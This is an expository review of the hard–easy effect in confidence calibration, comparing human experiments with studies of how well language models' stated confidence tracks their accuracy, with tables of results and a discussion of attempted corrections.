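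Moore and Healy's predictions require only that a person's estimate fall between what the person expected and what happened. They do not claim that people follow probability theory exactly.

### Why comparisons with other people reverse the pattern

On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but also thought that they had done worse than others, which seems contradictory if overconfidence is a single trait. In the model, this happens because people know less about other people's performance than about their own, so their estimates for others stay closer to the score they expected beforehand. On a hard quiz, they overestimate their own score a little and everyone else's a lot, and so conclude that they are below average. The reverse happens on an easy quiz, where they underestimate everyone else's score more than their own and conclude that they are above average.

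The regressions support this. For people's estimates of the other participant's score, the coefficient was 0.28 on their earlier expectation and 0.08 on their own score. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64, so people generally ranked themselves too low on the quizzes where they overestimated themselves most.

The same reversal appears outside the experiment. Moore and Healy cite a study in which students thought, on average, that they had only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, even though the quiz would be just as hard for their opponent. Beginning drivers, who find driving difficult, tend to think they are worse than average, and experienced drivers tend to think they are better.

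A study of the hard–easy effect therefore has to specify what people are judging, because on the same hard test researchers will find overconfidence if they ask people to estimate their scores and underconfidence if they ask for ranks.

### Does the effect survive incentives?

If the effect came from carelessness, paying people for accuracy should reduce it. Moore and Healy did pay their participants, who could earn up to $25 for their rank on a quiz and up to $2 for each set of predictions, scored by a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Each person received the average of their earnings over five randomly chosen rounds. But Grieco and Hogarth (2009) and Murad and colleagues (2016) claimed that the effect disappears when people have incentives.

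*Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* describes a later experiment that contradicts this claim. The researchers randomly assigned online participants either 20 easy or 20 hard puzzles from Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Participants then made a series of bets on their score and rank, and one randomly chosen question determined their bonus of up to $7.

The bets separated people's beliefs from how much they liked betting on themselves. For example, the researchers looked for the score at which someone was equally willing to bet on scoring higher or lower. That person must consider the two outcomes equally likely, however much they like or dislike uncertain bets.

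The main analysis covered 289 people who had understood the instructions.

| | Hard puzzles (134 people) | Easy puzzles (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 42.1% | 72.3% |
| Actual score | 20.8% | 83.9% |
| Overestimation | +21.3 points | −11.6 points |
| Expected percentile rank | 47.3 | 70.1 |
| Actual percentile rank | 58.0 | 60.4 |

The hard–easy slope for scores was about −0.52, and the ranks showed the reverse pattern, as Moore and Healy had found. On the hard puzzles, 82% of people overestimated their score, and on the easy puzzles 78% underestimated it. Chance errors in measuring accuracy cannot explain this, because the researchers had chosen the puzzles for their difficulty and tested them on other people beforehand.

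The slope was about four times as steep as in the experiment with 18 quizzes. The Bayesian account can explain this if people are worse at telling whether they have solved a difficult visual puzzle than whether they know a fact, since they should then rely more on what they expected. The people solving puzzles also took only one test, so they could not learn from earlier results how hard it might be. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including how they measured people's beliefs.

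## Whether language models show the effect, 2022 to 2026

Most tests on people are short enough for luck to distort the results. A language model can answer thousands of questions, so researchers can measure its accuracy much more precisely. They can also ask it the same question in several formats without its earlier answers affecting the later ones.

Michael and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) among the papers suggesting that models might become better calibrated as they grew more sophisticated. That paper used the probabilities that a model computes internally. Later studies mostly rely on the confidence a model states, partly because companies often keep the internal probabilities private. These studies have generally found that models are overconfident, and more so on harder questions.

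### Confidence that barely follows accuracy

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) based their tests on Moore and Healy's experiment with 18 quizzes. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions on physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a common test of models' knowledge. The expert questions came from GPQA, written by people who have or are working towards a PhD.

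In one format, the model answered ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. The table shows Llama's results in physics and chemistry. Xu and colleagues report accuracy and ECE. Assuming the model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals the overconfidence score, and adding it to accuracy gives the model's average estimate.

| Questions | Proportion correct | ECE | Implied average estimate |
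|---|---|---|---|
| High-school chemistry | 65.0% | 15.0 points | 80.0% |
| High-school physics | 56.7% | 23.3 points | 80.0% |
| College physics | 53.0% | 27.0 points | 80.0% |
| College chemistry | 53.0% | 27.0 points | 80.0% |
| Expert physics | 35.6% | 45.6 points | 81.2% |
| Expert chemistry | 35.6% | 47.2 points | 82.8% |

These figures are consistent with a model that estimated eight out of ten almost every time. Such a model has a hard–easy slope of −1, because its overconfidence score falls by one point for every point its accuracy rises.

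GPT-4o adjusted its estimates more. By the same calculation, its average estimate in physics and chemistry fell from about 90% on high-school questions to 71% on expert ones, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 40%.

Xu and colleagues concluded that the models were less sensitive to difficulty than people. However, they compared the models with Moore and Healy's students, who adjusted unusually well, with a slope of only about −0.12. The difference looks smaller against other human results. When the models stated their confidence in each answer separately, the physics and chemistry figures imply a slope of about −0.8 for all three models, compared with −0.72 for the selected samples of people in Juslin and colleagues' 2000 review. The models did have more room to adjust their confidence, because their questions had four options instead of two.

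A model can even be more confident on harder questions. Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 open-ended questions from each of two collections. On the easier collection, NaturalQuestions, it was 77% confident and 74% correct. On the harder one, SimpleQA, it was 87% confident and 31% correct. A model with constant confidence would not show this increase, so something about the SimpleQA questions must have raised GPT-4o's confidence without helping it answer. But the two collections differ in more than difficulty.

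*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) avoided that problem by changing the difficulty of the same questions. Six models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions without answer options, then again with the right answer listed among three plausible wrong ones.

| | Correct without options | ECE without options | Correct with options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.45 | 73% | 0.04 |
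| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 0.61 | 65% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0.75 | 47% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.81 | 44% | 0.36 |

The other two models, both small, had results close to Llama's. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but a model that is right 5% of the time can be at most 5 points underconfident, so an error of 81 points has to be overconfidence. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was between 77% and 86% in both formats. Even a model that can only guess should be more confident when given four options, because a quarter of its guesses would be right. Yet accuracy was about 40 points higher with the options, and confidence did not rise with it. These estimates are rough because the models sometimes declined to answer, one of them on a third of the open-ended questions.

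Stated confidence also responds to cues that have little to do with accuracy. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the models stated higher confidence as experts, but their accuracy was similar in both roles.

### Twelve models on standard and hard tasks

The models in those two studies date from 2024 or earlier. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues tested 12 models, including several from late 2025, on 38 tasks. The standard tasks included naming chemical elements, translating proverbs and finding checkmate in one move. The hard tasks, such as competitive programming and answering questions about documents of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), came from tests that challenge leading models.

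After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers converted the ratings into estimated probabilities of success and subtracted accuracy to get an overconfidence score.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | +10.8 points | +37.2 points | 26.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 points | +19.6 points | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +15.7 points | +33.1 points | 17.4 |
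| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.2 points | +34.0 points | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | +16.5 points | +33.6 points | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25.2 points | +49.2 points | 24.0 |
| Average of the other six models | +28.3 points | +50.3 points | 22.0 |

All 12 models were more overconfident on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, by 12 to 40 points. Only Claude was underconfident on the standard tasks; the other models were overconfident on both. Larger models tended to have smaller errors on standard tasks, but even large models remained badly calibrated on hard ones.

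The size of these scores is less certain than their direction. Nobody told the models that a rating of 7 meant a 70% chance of being right, so part of each score may come from converting ratings to probabilities. The conversion was the same for both groups of tasks, so the increase between them is more reliable than either score alone.

Strict marking could also have added to the increase. Most of the standard tasks were multiple choice, so a computer could easily check the answers. The hard tasks included 824 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions released in early 2025. Bhattacharyya and colleagues required an exact match with the official answer, which may be stricter than the exam's usual marking. A right answer in a different form would have counted as an error and made the model look more overconfident.

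Humanity's Last Exam is also an extreme case of question selection. Phan and colleagues (2025) removed candidate questions that leading models could already answer, and reported that the models had low accuracy and poor calibration on the rest. Even a model that was calibrated over all the candidate questions would look overconfident on the remaining ones, because the filter removed many of the questions it answered correctly. This problem should be smaller for later models, whose answers weren't used in the filtering.

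Errors in the official answers can have the same effect. Audits found that about 30% of the original questions examined had official answers that contradicted published research. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore took their biology and chemistry questions from a checked subset, but they took the mathematics and physics questions, 668 of the 824, from the original exam. High overconfidence on this exam is therefore weak evidence about how a model would do on equally difficult questions chosen without regard to its failures.

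### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues designed their study to test the hard–easy effect more directly and preregistered it, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. They also tested six chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

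Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, so they were overconfident by 9 points. This figure depends heavily on the mix of questions, as the averages for each set show.

| Question set | Questions | Proportion correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
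| BoolQ (true or false) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT (logic problems for law-school applicants) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 points |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

If each set counts equally, average confidence is 80% and average accuracy is 73%. A study with more reading questions would have found even less overconfidence.

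HaluEval does not fit on the same scale of difficulty. The researchers supplied an answer to each question, told the models it was their own, and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of the answers were deliberately false, so the 52% reflects how the set was made and does not measure how hard it is to spot a false answer.

Among the other sets, the models were underconfident on the two easiest and most overconfident on the logic problems. But accuracy alone does not determine how overconfident or underconfident they are. People typically change from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75% or 80% correct, while the models were 10 points overconfident on BoolQ, where they got 82% correct. They were also more underconfident on the reading questions than on the science questions, although the two sets were almost equally easy.

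The average for the logic problems combines two different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini models got 95% to 97% of the problems right, while the other seven models got 29% to 45%.

| | Proportion correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models that found the problems easy | 96% | 94% | −2 points |
| Seven models that found them hard | 37% | 78% | +41 points |

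The groups answered the same logic problems, but their accuracy differed by 59 points and their confidence by only 16. The wording of the problems therefore did not make every model overconfident. How hard a problem was depended on the model, and the models' confidence reflected little of that difference.

Models also differed in their overall confidence. The model o3 was 15 points underconfident on the logic problems and the science questions, and 22 points on the reading questions. It was only 3 points underconfident on the true-or-false questions, where its accuracy was lowest. Its underconfidence shrank as the questions got harder, which is a hard–easy effect with hardly any overconfidence.

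Michael and colleagues departed from their plan by using only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic problems from 230 to 86. The remaining problems may not be typical. The researchers also stopped treating a planned comparison with the models' internal probabilities as a main test, because the models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written that the answer is C, the probability it computes for the letter C is a poor measure of how sure it was beforehand.

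### How LifeEval fixes the difficulty in advance

When a model's confidence differs between science, reading and logic questions, the cause could be difficulty or some other difference between the questions. LifeEval removes this uncertainty by using the same task throughout. The model guesses a person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within a permitted error, called the radius. Only the radius (from 1 to 20 years) and the person's sex and current age change.

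United States life tables give $q_i(s)$, the chance that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. For someone who has already reached age $a$, the chance of surviving to age $i$ is

$$S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr).$$

The chance that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years of the truth is then

$$p(k,r \mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s).$$

Ages below $a$ add nothing, since the person has already lived past them.

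This example uses a man who has reached 90, a radius of one year, and invented round figures for his chance of dying at each age.

| Age | Chance of reaching it | Chance of dying at that age, once reached | Chance that he dies at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100% | 16% | 16.0% |
| 91 | 84% | 18% | 15.1% |
| 92 | 68.9% | 20% | 13.8% |
| 93 | 55.1% | 22% | 12.1% |

A guess of 91 covers ages 90 to 92 and has a 45% chance of being close enough. No other guess has a better chance, so the question's difficulty is 55%. A guess of 92 covers ages 91 to 93 and has a 41% chance. If a model guesses 92 with 60% confidence, it is 19 points overconfident. The worse guess lowers the model's accuracy but does not change the question's difficulty.

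The formula also uses the probability from the life tables in place of a single outcome. Michael and colleagues had preregistered a plan to mark each guess as right or wrong. The change made the test better, because luck no longer affects a model's accuracy.

### What the models did

The models' confidence changed much less than their chances of being right.

| Radius | Mean confidence | Actual probability | Overconfidence score |
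|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Bad guessing does not explain this. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models were right between 53% and 55% of the time, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 48% of the time. The models differed far more in confidence. Claude Haiku 3 was 80% confident on average, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 4, although their guesses were about equally good.

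Michael and colleagues measured the hard–easy slope by regressing each model's overconfidence score on question difficulty. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. A positive slope means that overconfidence rises with difficulty.

A slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Since the models guessed almost as well as possible, their accuracy fell by roughly one point for each point of difficulty. If their overconfidence score rose by $b$ points for each point of difficulty, their confidence must have fallen by only about $1-b$ points. The table shows the result for an 80-point rise in difficulty, about the difference between the 20-year and 1-year questions.

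| | Slope | Fall in confidence when difficulty rises by 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.996 | 0.3 points |
| Chat models, average | 0.732 | 21 points |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.168 | 67 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.053 | 76 points |

Claude Haiku 3 was almost as confident of guessing within one year as within twenty. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the ideal.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues count as a chat model, had a slope of only 0.192 and was one of the four models that did well on the logic problems. Without it, the chat models' average slope would be 0.84. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and more capable than the chat models, so the comparison does not show that reasoning itself improved their confidence.

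### Which results could be artefacts

Luck cannot explain the LifeEval slopes, because the accuracy figures come from a formula. It cannot explain much of the difference between the other sets either. Even on the 86 logic problems, luck would typically change a model's accuracy by only about 5 points, while the seven models for which they were hard were 41 points overconfident on average.

The limits of the confidence scale explain only a little of the effect. The 2000 review estimated that random errors in people's reports have a standard deviation of 14 points. If models' reports contained errors of that size, the average report would be about 12% at the bottom and 90% at the top. The actual averages were 34.2% and 80.5%. Many models also rounded their confidence to a multiple of 5%, but rounding to the nearest multiple changes a report by at most 2.5 points.

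The results on easy science questions are less certain. Accuracy was 96%, so random errors of the same size could produce most or all of the 5 points of underconfidence. Such errors would less easily account for the 12 points on the reading questions.

LifeEval's questions cover different ages and radii and were not picked for surprising answers, so misleading questions are not a plausible cause of the effect there. Every question also includes the radius, which gives the models information about difficulty that Moore and Healy's rational judge lacks. A model with little information about lifespans might reasonably put its chance of being within one year at either 5% or 15%, but it should still put its chance of being within twenty years much higher.

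The remaining worry is that some models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in all 8,261 responses and look for signs of specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence in 22% of responses and weak evidence in another 27%. The strong cases were concentrated in a few models.

| | Slope on all questions | Responses with strong evidence of the tables | Slope where there was no evidence |
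|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.053 | 71.5% | 0.053 (45 questions) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.092 | 71.0% | 0.080 (35 questions) |
| o3 | 0.189 | 50.1% | 0.412 (36 questions) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.180 | 0.1% | 0.177 (692 questions) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.327 | 0.3% | 0.264 (483 questions) |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.996 | 0% | 0.990 (731 questions) |

Exposure to the tables casts much more doubt on the good results than on the bad ones. A model that remembers the actual probabilities can be well calibrated here and still judge difficulty poorly elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave too few responses without clear signs of the tables to rule this out. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses had no such signs, so its results are better evidence that a model can adjust without the tables. But this check would miss a model that used a memorised figure without mentioning it.

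This doubt does not apply to the hard–easy effect in the chat models. Their average slope was 0.728 in responses that showed no evidence of the tables, almost the same as before. If the models had learned the tables, their failure to adjust would be even less justified.

Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to regression to the mean, arguing that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Noise may contribute, but random errors around the right answer would largely cancel out over the nearly 200 questions at each radius. They would not make a model like Claude Haiku 3 give almost the same confidence at every radius. It behaves more like Griffin and Tversky's students, who made too little use of figures showing how easy it was to tell two coins apart. In at least some chat models, then, much of the effect comes from how the model judges its own accuracy.

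LifeEval is one narrow task, and Michael and colleagues warn that it may not represent others. The studies by Chhikara and by Xu and colleagues suggest that the same insensitivity extends to ordinary questions, at least in models from 2024. In both, the researchers set the levels of difficulty before seeing the results. But the expert questions and the SimpleQA questions may be unusually misleading, so we cannot tell from those studies how much of the overconfidence comes from the models and how much from the selection of questions.

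### Models' own ratings of difficulty

The newest models in these tests of stated confidence date from late 2025, and none of the studies tests for the hard–easy effect in the confidence of models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that included some 2026 models, such as Qwen3.7 Max, but asked them about difficulty instead of confidence.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a single verifiable answer. The problems were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them in that form. Every model attempted each version of a problem five times and, in a separate request, rated the problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

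The ratings predicted success poorly. Their correlation with accuracy was −0.185, whereas perfect predictions would have a correlation close to −1. The table divides the model–problem pairs into four groups by the model's rating.

| Difficulty rating | Proportion correct | Never solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 67% | 14% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 68% | 13% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59% | 20% |
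| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38% | 42% |

The models could pick out many of the hardest problems, but they could not tell the easiest from those of medium difficulty. The link between difficulty ratings and accuracy was even weaker across models, since those that rated the problems as harder on average were not noticeably less accurate (rank correlation −0.07).

These figures may understate what a single model can do, because models probably use a 1-to-10 scale differently, and pooling their ratings mixes those differences with differences between problems. A difficulty rating is also different from a confidence rating, since a model could rate a problem as hard for most students and still be sure of its own answer.

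The experiment mainly tested the effect of adding an irrelevant passage to a problem. The passage had a median length of 37 words and did not change the correct answer. It lowered accuracy by 12 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Yet the models rated the problems with the passage as easier, by 0.18 on the ten-point scale. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the difficulty ratings clearly did not rise enough to match the fall in accuracy.

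Akimitsu takes this as a sign that the models' confidence moved in the wrong direction, but the ratings do not support so strong a claim. The irrelevant passage does resemble the misleading questions in Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, which lower people's accuracy without lowering their confidence.

Ratings given after an attempt look more useful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked their 12 models how much effort they had put into each task, and treated a low rating as a prediction of success. Averaged over the models, these predictions matched accuracy almost exactly on the standard tasks and were 13 points too high on the hard ones. Confidence was about 20 points too high on the standard tasks and 42 on the hard ones. The effort ratings therefore show a smaller hard–easy effect than confidence does. They were also usually better than confidence at distinguishing right answers from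 wrong ones.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain why one kind of rating did better. Akimitsu's models rated problems before solving them, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues' models had already produced an answer. Akimitsu's problems were also all of a similar kind, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues' tasks ranged from simple recall to research-level mathematics, which made differences in difficulty easier to detect. It is not clear whether effort ratings would do as well on 60 similar economics problems.

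## Attempts to correct confidence, and what happens when difficulty changes

Researchers have tried many ways of correcting overconfidence, but they have usually tested them on questions of one level of difficulty. In such a test, a remedy that lowers every confidence report looks as good as one that makes confidence follow difficulty. The two give different results when the difficulty changes. For example, subtracting 10 points from every report lowers a judge's confidence by the same amount on a hard test as on an easy one.

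| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 60% | 90% |
| Mean confidence before the correction | 70% | 80% |
| Overconfidence score before | +10 points | −10 points |
| Mean confidence after the correction | 60% | 70% |
| Overconfidence score after | 0 | −20 points |

Subtracting a constant from the judge's confidence removes the calibration error on the hard test but doubles it on the easy one. The hard–easy slope stays at −0.67 because the subtraction doesn't change how much confidence rises with accuracy. To remove the effect, the judge would have to be 30 points more confident on the easy test than on the hard one, instead of 10.

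### Training and feedback in people

The most intensive training study is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980). In its first experiment, people made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. The feedback included a calibration graph and an overconfidence score, which the researchers discussed with each person for five to ten minutes (Stone and Opel, 2000, *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*). People's calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions gave the same result. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

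People who quickly learn to correct their confidence have probably learned something simple. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought in *Reasons for Confidence* that these people had learned to raise or lower the numbers they reported. This fits the 1980 comparison with experts, in which trained people were less confident than untrained people but no more sensitive to difficulty.

Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) warned in *Categorical Confidence* that people might respond to feedback by mechanically lowering their stated confidence, which works only if the next test is as hard as the last. Someone who learns that they are overconfident on a hard task might then become very underconfident on an easy one.

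They therefore tried a method that would not hint at which way to adjust. They asked 175 people to sort 50 hard questions into piles by how sure they were of their answers, and only then to give each pile a probability. People had to look through the whole test before giving any numbers, so they had a chance to notice how hard it was. The participants were still 72% confident and 60% correct, which is 12 points of overconfidence, the same as in an earlier group that answered the questions in the usual way.

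In *Overconfidence: Feedback and Item Difficulty Effects*, Pulford and Colman (1997) tested feedback at three levels of difficulty. They took 60 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit and used a pilot study to sort them into hard, medium and easy. Each of 150 students answered 20 questions from one of these groups and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half of the students heard the correct answer after every question. This should have been a good setting for learning, because the difficulty stayed roughly the same throughout each student's test.

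Hearing the answers made no significant difference. The table shows the overconfidence scores for all the students together.

| | Hard questions | Medium questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 21% | 58% | 79% |
| Overconfidence score, whole test | +7.5 points | −9.5 points | −11.4 points |
| Questions 1 to 5 | +13.3 | −9.3 | −8.8 |
| Questions 6 to 10 | +18.0 | −12.8 | −10.0 |
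| Questions 11 to 15 | −0.2 | −12.3 | −13.9 |
| Questions 16 to 20 | −1.1 | −3.8 | −13.0 |

Overconfidence on the hard questions disappeared halfway through the test. Pulford and Colman think students noticed how badly they were doing, even when nobody told them the answers. But with only five questions in each block, the later questions may just have been easier.

The students with easy questions did not correct their confidence at all, including the half who were told after every question whether they had been right. Pulford and Colman suggest that the students may have suspected a trick or put their success down to luck. The result is hard to explain if people fail to adjust only because they don't know how difficult a test is.

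Two earlier studies that Pulford and Colman describe also suggest that people respond poorly to information about difficulty. Fischhoff and Slovic (1980) warned people that it might be impossible to tell Asian children's drawings from European ones, but the warning reduced their overconfidence by only about 5 per cent. Arkes and colleagues (1987) found that people who thought they were doing well on practice questions, and then learned that they had done badly, overcompensated and became underconfident, much as Fischhoff and colleagues had feared.

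Stone and Opel tested whether correcting people's overall level of confidence takes different training from improving their discrimination, which is their ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. They gave some people feedback on their probability judgements about art history and taught others about the art itself. The feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, while the teaching improved discrimination but made people more overconfident.

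Training also has a theoretical limit. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that judges who don't learn the outcomes as they go along can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar questions only if they regard the questions as independent. This condition fails when a judge doesn't know how hard the whole test is. For example, someone who thinks they are equally likely to get 60% or 90% of a test right can reasonably say 75% for every answer, but they already know that 75% will turn out to be too high or too low. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

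### Contrary reasons and missing information

A different approach is to change how people think about each question before they state their confidence. Koriat and colleagues asked people to write down every reason they could find for and against both possible answers. This made them much better calibrated, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers given with 90% or 100% confidence. In a second experiment, 200 people wrote down one reason supporting their answer, one reason contradicting it, or one of each, and only writing a contradicting reason by itself clearly helped.

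The study does not show whether the method works equally well on hard and easy tests, because all the sets of questions had nearly the same average difficulty. However, the reasons people gave suggest that it mainly lowers confidence overall. In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer correlated with the strength of their reasons for choosing it (0.66), but not with the strength of their reasons for the other answer. Koriat and colleagues concluded that having to find contradicting reasons lowers people's confidence in general, while their confidence in one answer compared with another still depends on the supporting reasons. A general drop in confidence would improve calibration on hard questions but worsen it on easy ones.

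In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to list information they were missing. Someone comparing the engines of several cars, for instance, might write that they didn't know whether one of the cars was an SUV. The researchers drew questions at random from nine topics. People answered ten in the usual way, then ten more after listing either missing information or reasons for the other answer. Listing missing information reduced their overconfidence from 5.5 to 0.8 points, while listing reasons for the other answer reduced it only from 4.5 to 3.4.

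They then separated the topics on which people were usually overconfident, such as the calories in food, from those on which people were calibrated or underconfident, such as the populations of US states.

| | Overconfidence before | After listing missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Four overconfident topics | +15.3 points | +6.8 points |
| Five other topics | −2.6 points | −3.9 points |

This is the best evidence from these studies that a remedy can lower people's confidence mainly where it is too high. Walters and colleagues used separate parts of the data to classify the topics and to measure the improvement, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation. But the difference between the two reductions, about 7 points, could be due to chance (p = 0.063). They sorted the topics by overconfidence rather than accuracy, so the result is only indirect evidence about hard and easy tests.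 The method also depends on people recognising what they don't know. Someone who has never heard that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium can't list it as missing information when judging whether a country has such weapons.

### How chat training makes models more confident

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and reply as an assistant. This further training, called instruction tuning, tends to make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU. The base models' internal probabilities had an average ECE of 0.06. Instruction tuning raised this to 0.19, although accuracy improved by about 4 points. Presenting the questions in the chat format,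 with separate messages for the user and the assistant, raised the ECE further to 0.22.

One possible cause is that training rewards confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, often gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were right.

The chat format seems to add to the problem because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each model a question with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The six models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the same answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences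 of 8 to 22 points.

This suggests an easy remedy that needs no retraining. The user lets the model answer, then presents that answer as the user's own and asks how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE by 10 to 26 points.

However, almost anything that lowered confidence would have done well in this test, including subtracting a constant from every confidence score. The researchers asked about all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be its own. Presenting them as the user's lowered the total to between 135% and 243%.

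Presenting a model's answers as the user's may help it recognise some of its errors. Models gave some wrong answers up to 60% confidence when the answers appeared to be their own, but almost no confidence when they appeared to come from the user. However, the change also lowered confidence in right answers, so it could make a model more underconfident on easy questions if it is already underconfident on them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report results for hard and easy questions separately.

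### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues went further by removing the answer altogether. Their method, answer-free confidence estimation, has three steps:

1. The researcher shows the model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without asking for the answers.
2. In a separate request, the researcher shows it the same ten questions and asks only for the letters of its answers.
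3. The researcher compares the estimate with the number of correct answers.

The closest comparison is with the quiz format, in which the model answers ten questions and estimates its score in the same reply. The table shows the average ECE on two hard sets (expert physics and chemistry) and two easy ones (high-school and college biology). The models got 29% to 40% of the hard questions right and 89% to 95% of the easy ones.

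| | Hard sets, quiz format | Hard sets, answer-free | Easy sets, quiz format | Easy sets, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46 points | 19 points | 7 points | 14 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 59 points | 19 points | 9 points | 14 points |
| GPT-4o | 31 points | 19 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Calibration error on the hard sets fell sharply for all three models. But it rose on the easy sets for Llama and Claude, and at least some of the new error was underconfidence. In college biology, for example, Llama got 90% right, so overconfidence could account for at most 10 points of its 17-point ECE. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

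Still, the method does more than lower every estimate by the same amount. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it limits what the average estimates could have been. In expert physics, Llama's average estimate fell from about 81% to at most 51%, a drop of 30 points or more. In college biology, it fell by no more than 23 points. GPT-4o improved on the hard sets at no cost on the easy ones, and its estimates followed accuracy more closely than those of the other two models. (Xu and colleagues say that its average ECE fell by 58% compared with asking for confidence in each answer. They seem to have swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude, and the separate results for GPT-4o imply a fall of about 43%.)

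GPT-4o's confidence changed even more on open-ended questions.

| | NaturalQuestions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 74% | 36% |
| Mean confidence, quiz format | 78% | 78% |
| Mean confidence, answer-free | 75% | 25% |

In the quiz format, GPT-4o was equally confident on both collections. When it did not have to answer, its confidence fell by 50 points from the easier collection to the harder one, while its accuracy fell by 38, and it was 11 points underconfident on the harder questions. The samples were small, and Xu and colleagues' ECE of 6 points for SimpleQA must be a mistake because it is smaller than the 11-point gap. But if the averages are right, the method made GPT-4o's confidence far more sensitive to difficulty.

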